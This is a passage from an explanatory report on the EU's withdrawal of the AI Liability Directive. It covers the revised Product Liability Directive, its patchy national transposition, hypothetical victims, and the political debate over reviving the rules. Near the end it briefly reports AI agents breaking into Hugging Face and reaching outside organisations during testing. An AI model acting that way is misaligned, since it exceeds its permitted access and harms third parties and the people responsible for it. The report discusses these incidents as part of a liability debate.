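Deadlock, redundancy and deregulation are compatible explanations for the withdrawal. Governments that thought existing law was enough had little reason to agree on new rules, and a Commission looking for proposals to drop could easily choose one that few governments wanted.

The push for simplification explains better than the Council's reluctance alone why the Commission dropped this proposal when it did. The Commission had seen the governments' objections by October 2024, yet it still listed the directive as pending in the leaked draft a few months later. It also kept other proposals that had stalled for longer. However, the direct evidence for this explanation is mainly one news report about Virkkunen's role and her own remarks afterwards.

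There is no direct evidence that industry lobbying or American pressure decided the matter. Either could have strengthened the Commission's wish to deregulate, but no published document or named official involved in the decision has linked the withdrawal to a particular lobbyist's request or a demand from Washington.

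## What law remains, and the dispute over reviving the rules

Without the AI Liability Directive, people harmed by AI systems in the EU can use product liability law for some kinds of damage and must rely on national law for the rest. Critics said the withdrawal would leave victims worse off, and many said it would also hurt the European companies that the Commission wanted to help.

### Objections from MEPs and consumer groups

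Voss made both complaints in February 2025. He told Kroet that the result would be "a Wild West approach to AI liability that benefits only Big Tech", and that "a fragmented patchwork of 27 different national legal systems" would suffocate European start-ups and smaller firms.

BEUC, the European consumer organisation, was more concerned with victims. In its press release of 12 February 2025, *EU Commission work plan scraps key consumer-relevant files*, director general Agustín Reyna said that people who use AI need to be sure "someone will be held accountable when something goes wrong". He told the Commission not to listen to industry alone.

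On 7 April BEUC, ARTICLE 19, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, CDT Europe, Enforce and Mozilla wrote to Virkkunen and McGrath, urging the Commission to start preparing new AI liability rules. In BEUC's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025), they argued that such rules would give everyone affected by AI a fairer path to compensation, prevent fragmentation of the EU's single market and increase trust in AI.

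Voss and Benifei sent their own letter that month to von der Leyen as well as the two Commissioners. They proposed updating the directive in the digital simplification package due at the end of the year, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*. MLex's *AI Liability Directive withdrawal in EU triggers concern over legal gaps* (2025) adds that the two MEPs feared legal fragmentation and weaker protection for victims.

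According to *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* (Nannini, 2025), they also complained in the letter that negotiators had dropped important safeguards from the AI Act on the promise that the AI Liability Directive would cover them. Benifei had helped lead those negotiations, so he was well placed to know, though he also had a reason to present the withdrawal as a broken bargain. The Commission's proposal to simplify the AI Act, published on 19 November 2025, did not bring the liability rules back.

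### The patchwork claim

Nannini makes the business argument in the most detail. A company that sells an AI system across the EU has to find out how courts in each country handle disclosure, proof and causation, then assess and insure its risks accordingly. A start-up has little money for this, while a large American company already employs the lawyers it needs. Nannini concludes that dropping a common EU law can complicate business for the European firms that the law was expected to burden.

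This is plausible, but Nannini has not measured it. The article is a conceptual analysis, and its figures come from other areas of law. It cites an 8.1% average fall in company profits due to the General Data Protection Regulation, clinical trials costing €50,000 to €500,000 under the rules for medical devices, and tax compliance costs of 1.9% of turnover. None of these figures measures what differences in liability law cost an AI company. The data protection figure fits particularly poorly because that regulation applies directly in every member state, which suggests that common EU rules can be expensive too.

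National liability laws already differed before the withdrawal. "We have 27 different liability laws in the Member States", Voss told IMCO two weeks before the announcement, according to Agence Europe. Frattone pointed out on Verfassungsblog that even with the directive, companies would still have needed experts in each country's law, because the directive left the substance of liability law to member states. She concluded that the withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses.

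The revised Product Liability Directive gives some support to Virkkunen's objection that member states would have implemented the AI Liability Directive differently. The revised directive generally forbids countries to be stricter or more lenient than the EU text, yet their versions already differ. One of its presumptions applies only if the claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving the case. Finland and Sweden left out "excessive" in their drafts, which may make the presumption easier to obtain, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026). The AI Liability Directive would have set only minimum rules, so national versions would probably have differed more.

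The directive could still have helped claimants without making national rules identical. Those in Lithuania or Austria would have gained a right to seek evidence before suing, even if neighbouring countries went further. Voss's description of a patchwork is therefore fair as an account of what victims face, but weaker as an argument that the directive would have spared companies much trouble.

ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* reports the opposite argument from some in industry, that the withdrawal could "clean up the patchwork of AI regulation". They presumably meant that companies would have one fewer EU law to comply with.

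National courts' rulings on AI liability may also become more alike without a directive. Nannini cites the legal scholar Rimkute, who expects the EU principle of effectiveness to influence AI liability cases, especially those involving breaches of the AI Act. Under this principle, national procedure must not make it practically impossible to enforce rights under EU law. Nannini expects the results to vary a good deal between countries, and earlier cases on automated decisions give some support for this. The German court in the 2014 credit-scoring case sided with the company, while a court in The Hague held in 2020 that an automated system for targeting fraud investigations violated the right to private life. The two cases involved different legal questions, so the comparison is rough.

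### The revised Product Liability Directive

Member states must write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December, according to *EU Product Liability Directive*, a progress report by the law firm Reed Smith. The EU has corrected the original text, which read "after 9 December". Older products remain under the old rules, so people harmed by AI systems already on sale may not benefit from the reform.

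The new rules extend manufacturers' strict liability to software, including AI. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) explain in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* that manufacturers are also responsible for defects that arise after the sale, while the product is still under their control. A developer can therefore be liable for failing to provide a security update.

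Victims can claim for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and lost or corrupted data. There is no longer a minimum amount for property damage. In Austria, for example, claimants have had to bear the first €500 themselves (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). National law determines whether someone with a covered injury can also recover money for pain and suffering.

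The directive does not cover purely financial loss, violations of personality rights, damage to property used for business, or discrimination on its own.

Claimants get considerable help with proof. Freeman and colleagues describe three situations in which a court may presume part of the case:

- **Defect:** the damage results from an "obvious malfunction" during reasonably foreseeable use.
- **Causal link:** the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from that defect.
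- **Defect, causal link or both:** the claimant still faces excessive technical difficulties after disclosure, but shows that the defect or the link is likely.

For the harms it covers, this is more generous than the withdrawn proposal, under which the victim still had to establish fault.

When a court orders a defendant to disclose evidence, it can also require the defendant to present that evidence in an easily understandable form. For a claimant facing thousands of lines of machine logs, that may matter as much as getting the documents. According to Reed Smith, Belgium's government acknowledges that the disclosure requirement goes beyond the country's existing rules on producing documents.

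Countries are implementing the disclosure rules differently. Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to create new documents by compiling existing information. Finland's draft limits orders to existing evidence and rules out using fines or bailiffs to enforce them. Under Croatia's draft, a court could presume a defect if the defendant withheld evidence, which would give companies a reason to comply.

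Manufacturers also escape liability if they prove that scientific and technical knowledge at the time of release was not advanced enough for anyone to find the defect. Freeman and colleagues list nine countries that have kept this defence in their laws or draft laws, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, in some cases with exceptions for certain products. Finland excludes the defence, as it did under the old rules.

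The defence could be important for AI, because a trained model may behave in ways its developer did not expect. But it does not apply if better testing could have revealed the defect, so courts will have to decide what testing was possible at the time.

When the defence succeeds, national fault-based law may still apply, and Frattone thinks the AI Liability Directive would have been particularly valuable in such cases. But it might not have helped much against the developer, because a company that could not have found a defect has probably not been careless. A claim against the business using the system would be more promising. Faegre Drinker adds that it is unsettled in Germany whether victims can still bring fault-based claims alongside the new product liability rules.

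### Late national laws

Less than four months before the deadline, only three of the 27 member states had finished transposing the directive, according to Reed Smith.

| Stage in late summer 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
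| First steps, no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

*Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) reported that Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, was due to vote on its law on 8 October. *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a German press release, announced that the law passed that week. At least four countries' parliaments have therefore approved the new rules. Slovakia and the Netherlands were also well advanced by late summer.

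Januschewsky reports that Austria published a draft law and consulted on it until 12 November, but that five days before the 9 December deadline the government had still not sent a bill to parliament. Someone injured in Austria by software released on 9 December may therefore have to rely on the old law at first.

### Why AI Act fines do not compensate victims

According to Soares, Benifei pointed out in October 2026 that regulators can fine a company for breaking the AI Act, but the person it harmed gets none of the money. Frattone writes that the only rights individuals can act on under the Act are to get an explanation and to complain to the authorities that supervise the market, neither of which leads to damages.

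The Act can still help someone who sues under national law. A judge can use its requirements as a benchmark for how careful a developer should have been, so a regulator's finding of a breach could be useful evidence of fault. The victim must still prove the damage and the causal link.

Even that benchmark will not apply to many high-risk systems for some time. In spring 2026 Parliament and the Council both favoured postponing the duties for the category that includes recruitment tools until 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the package has since become law and delayed a core part of the Act. The delay would also have weakened the AI Liability Directive, which relied on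 the same duties.

### Two victims under present law

Suppose the Commission's cleaning robot goes on sale in 2027, in a country that has transposed the revised Product Liability Directive, and hits a stroller. The baby's family can sue the manufacturer without proving carelessness, and can ask the court to order disclosure of the robot's logs. The judge may well consider driving into a stroller an obvious malfunction and presume that the robot was defective. Injury in a collision is a typical result of failing to detect obstacles, so the judge could also presume that the defect caused the injury.

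To claim against the manufacturer of the whole machine, the family need not work out whether the software or the steering failed, because both are parts of the same product. Working this out was the difficulty in the Dutch vacuum-cleaner example. The manufacturer could also be liable if it controlled the software and failed to supply a necessary update.

The family has a harder case if the robot had no defect but the cleaning company never installed an update, or its employee ignored a warning. They would have to sue the company under national law and, where that law requires it, prove fault and causation without the help the AI Liability Directive might have given. They could face the same difficulty if the manufacturer proved that nobody could have discovered the defect.

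The rejected job applicant is in a worse position. She has suffered no injury or property damage, so the Product Liability Directive does not help her, however badly the hiring tool worked. Nannini lists discrimination in hiring among the harms for which remedies now vary widely depending on where people live.

She does have some protection against the employer. Under the EU's 2006 directive on equal treatment of men and women at work, the employer must prove that there was no discrimination once she establishes facts from which a court may presume it. Her problem is getting those facts. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, although a refusal to provide any information could count against the employer.

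A claim against the developer would be harder, because she would generally have to prove under national law that the developer was careless, that its carelessness lowered her score and that the score kept her from getting the interview. In France she might get a court order for evidence before suing, but in Austria or Lithuania she generally could not, and would have to decide whether to risk a lawsuit without seeing how the developer had tested the tool.

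The withdrawal therefore deprived her of a way to obtain the developer's records and of a presumption about what its carelessness had caused. Neither was certain to help, because the directive might not have covered her case if a recruiter had looked at her score before rejecting her.

### Calls for revival

After the withdrawal was decided, a study requested by the Legal Affairs committee and finished in July 2025 examined how the directive might return. The headline of Agence Europe's *European Parliament wants to resurrect AI Liability Directive, with some fundamental changes* attributes the wish to revive it to Parliament, but an academic expert wrote the study, and it did not commit MEPs. On 3 December 2025 the committee rejected a proposal to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal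 action*.

Incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, revived the dispute in 2026. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that summer. The Commission began looking into reported incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had reached outside organisations during testing. According to Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Virkkunen repeatedly said at a Dublin summit in October that the AI Act was enough to address the risks of autonomous agents.

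Parliament debated the matter on 22 October. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese vice-president of the S&D group, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the legislation back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. She said that when a phone charger explodes, people call it dangerous junk and hold the manufacturer liable, and she saw no reason to treat AI companies differently.

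Arba Kokalari, a Swedish EPP member, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. She said the Greens and Socialists were living on "a completely different planet" for demanding more regulation while European developers were falling behind American and Chinese competitors. Kokalari had helped lead Parliament's work on the package that delayed part of the Act, so some of those rules did not yet apply.

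The AI Act does give regulators tools to deal with such incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them. But Kokalari's answer is about preventing and punishing bad conduct, and doesn't address her opponents' other question of who pays for the damage.

The Product Liability Directive is a poor fit for an agent that breaks into another company's systems during a test. The developer may not yet have placed the model on the market or put it into service, and the directive does not cover purely financial loss or damage to business property. The victim would probably have to rely on national law. Reviving the 2022 proposal would help only if the victim could establish fault, and the proposal's disclosure right covered only high-risk systems. Meeting Van Sparrentak's call for a law covering development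 would therefore require more than restoring the old text.

Benifei wants new rules mainly because of problems of proof. According to Soares, he argues that the withdrawal left victims with the same difficulties in proving fault and causation, particularly when an AI system makes decisions autonomously. His argument is stronger for claims of discrimination or financial loss than for physical injury, where the revised Product Liability Directive now provides its own presumptions.

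Voss still wants liability rules, but as part of a larger plan. In the October debate he proposed an international inspection regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with mandatory testing before release, incident reporting and liability requirements. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, said in his interview with Jahangir that Voss has also criticised the Commission's enforcement of the AI Act, saying that companies are not doing enough to avoid losing control of their models.

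Interest in responsibility for AI harm extends beyond the left. In November the liberal group Renew Europe published *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026), about a seminar on gaps in the laws protecting children online. Hahn, a member of the group, had considered existing liability law sufficient, and the publication does not mean that the group now supports reviving the directive.

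The Commission has not promised a new proposal. On 22 October, Síkela blamed the Council's reluctance and told Parliament that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already covered certain aspects of liability. This leaves open what should happen with the others. MEPs had also called for the directive's revival in written question E-10-2026-003743. The Commission does not appear to have published an answer by early December 2026.
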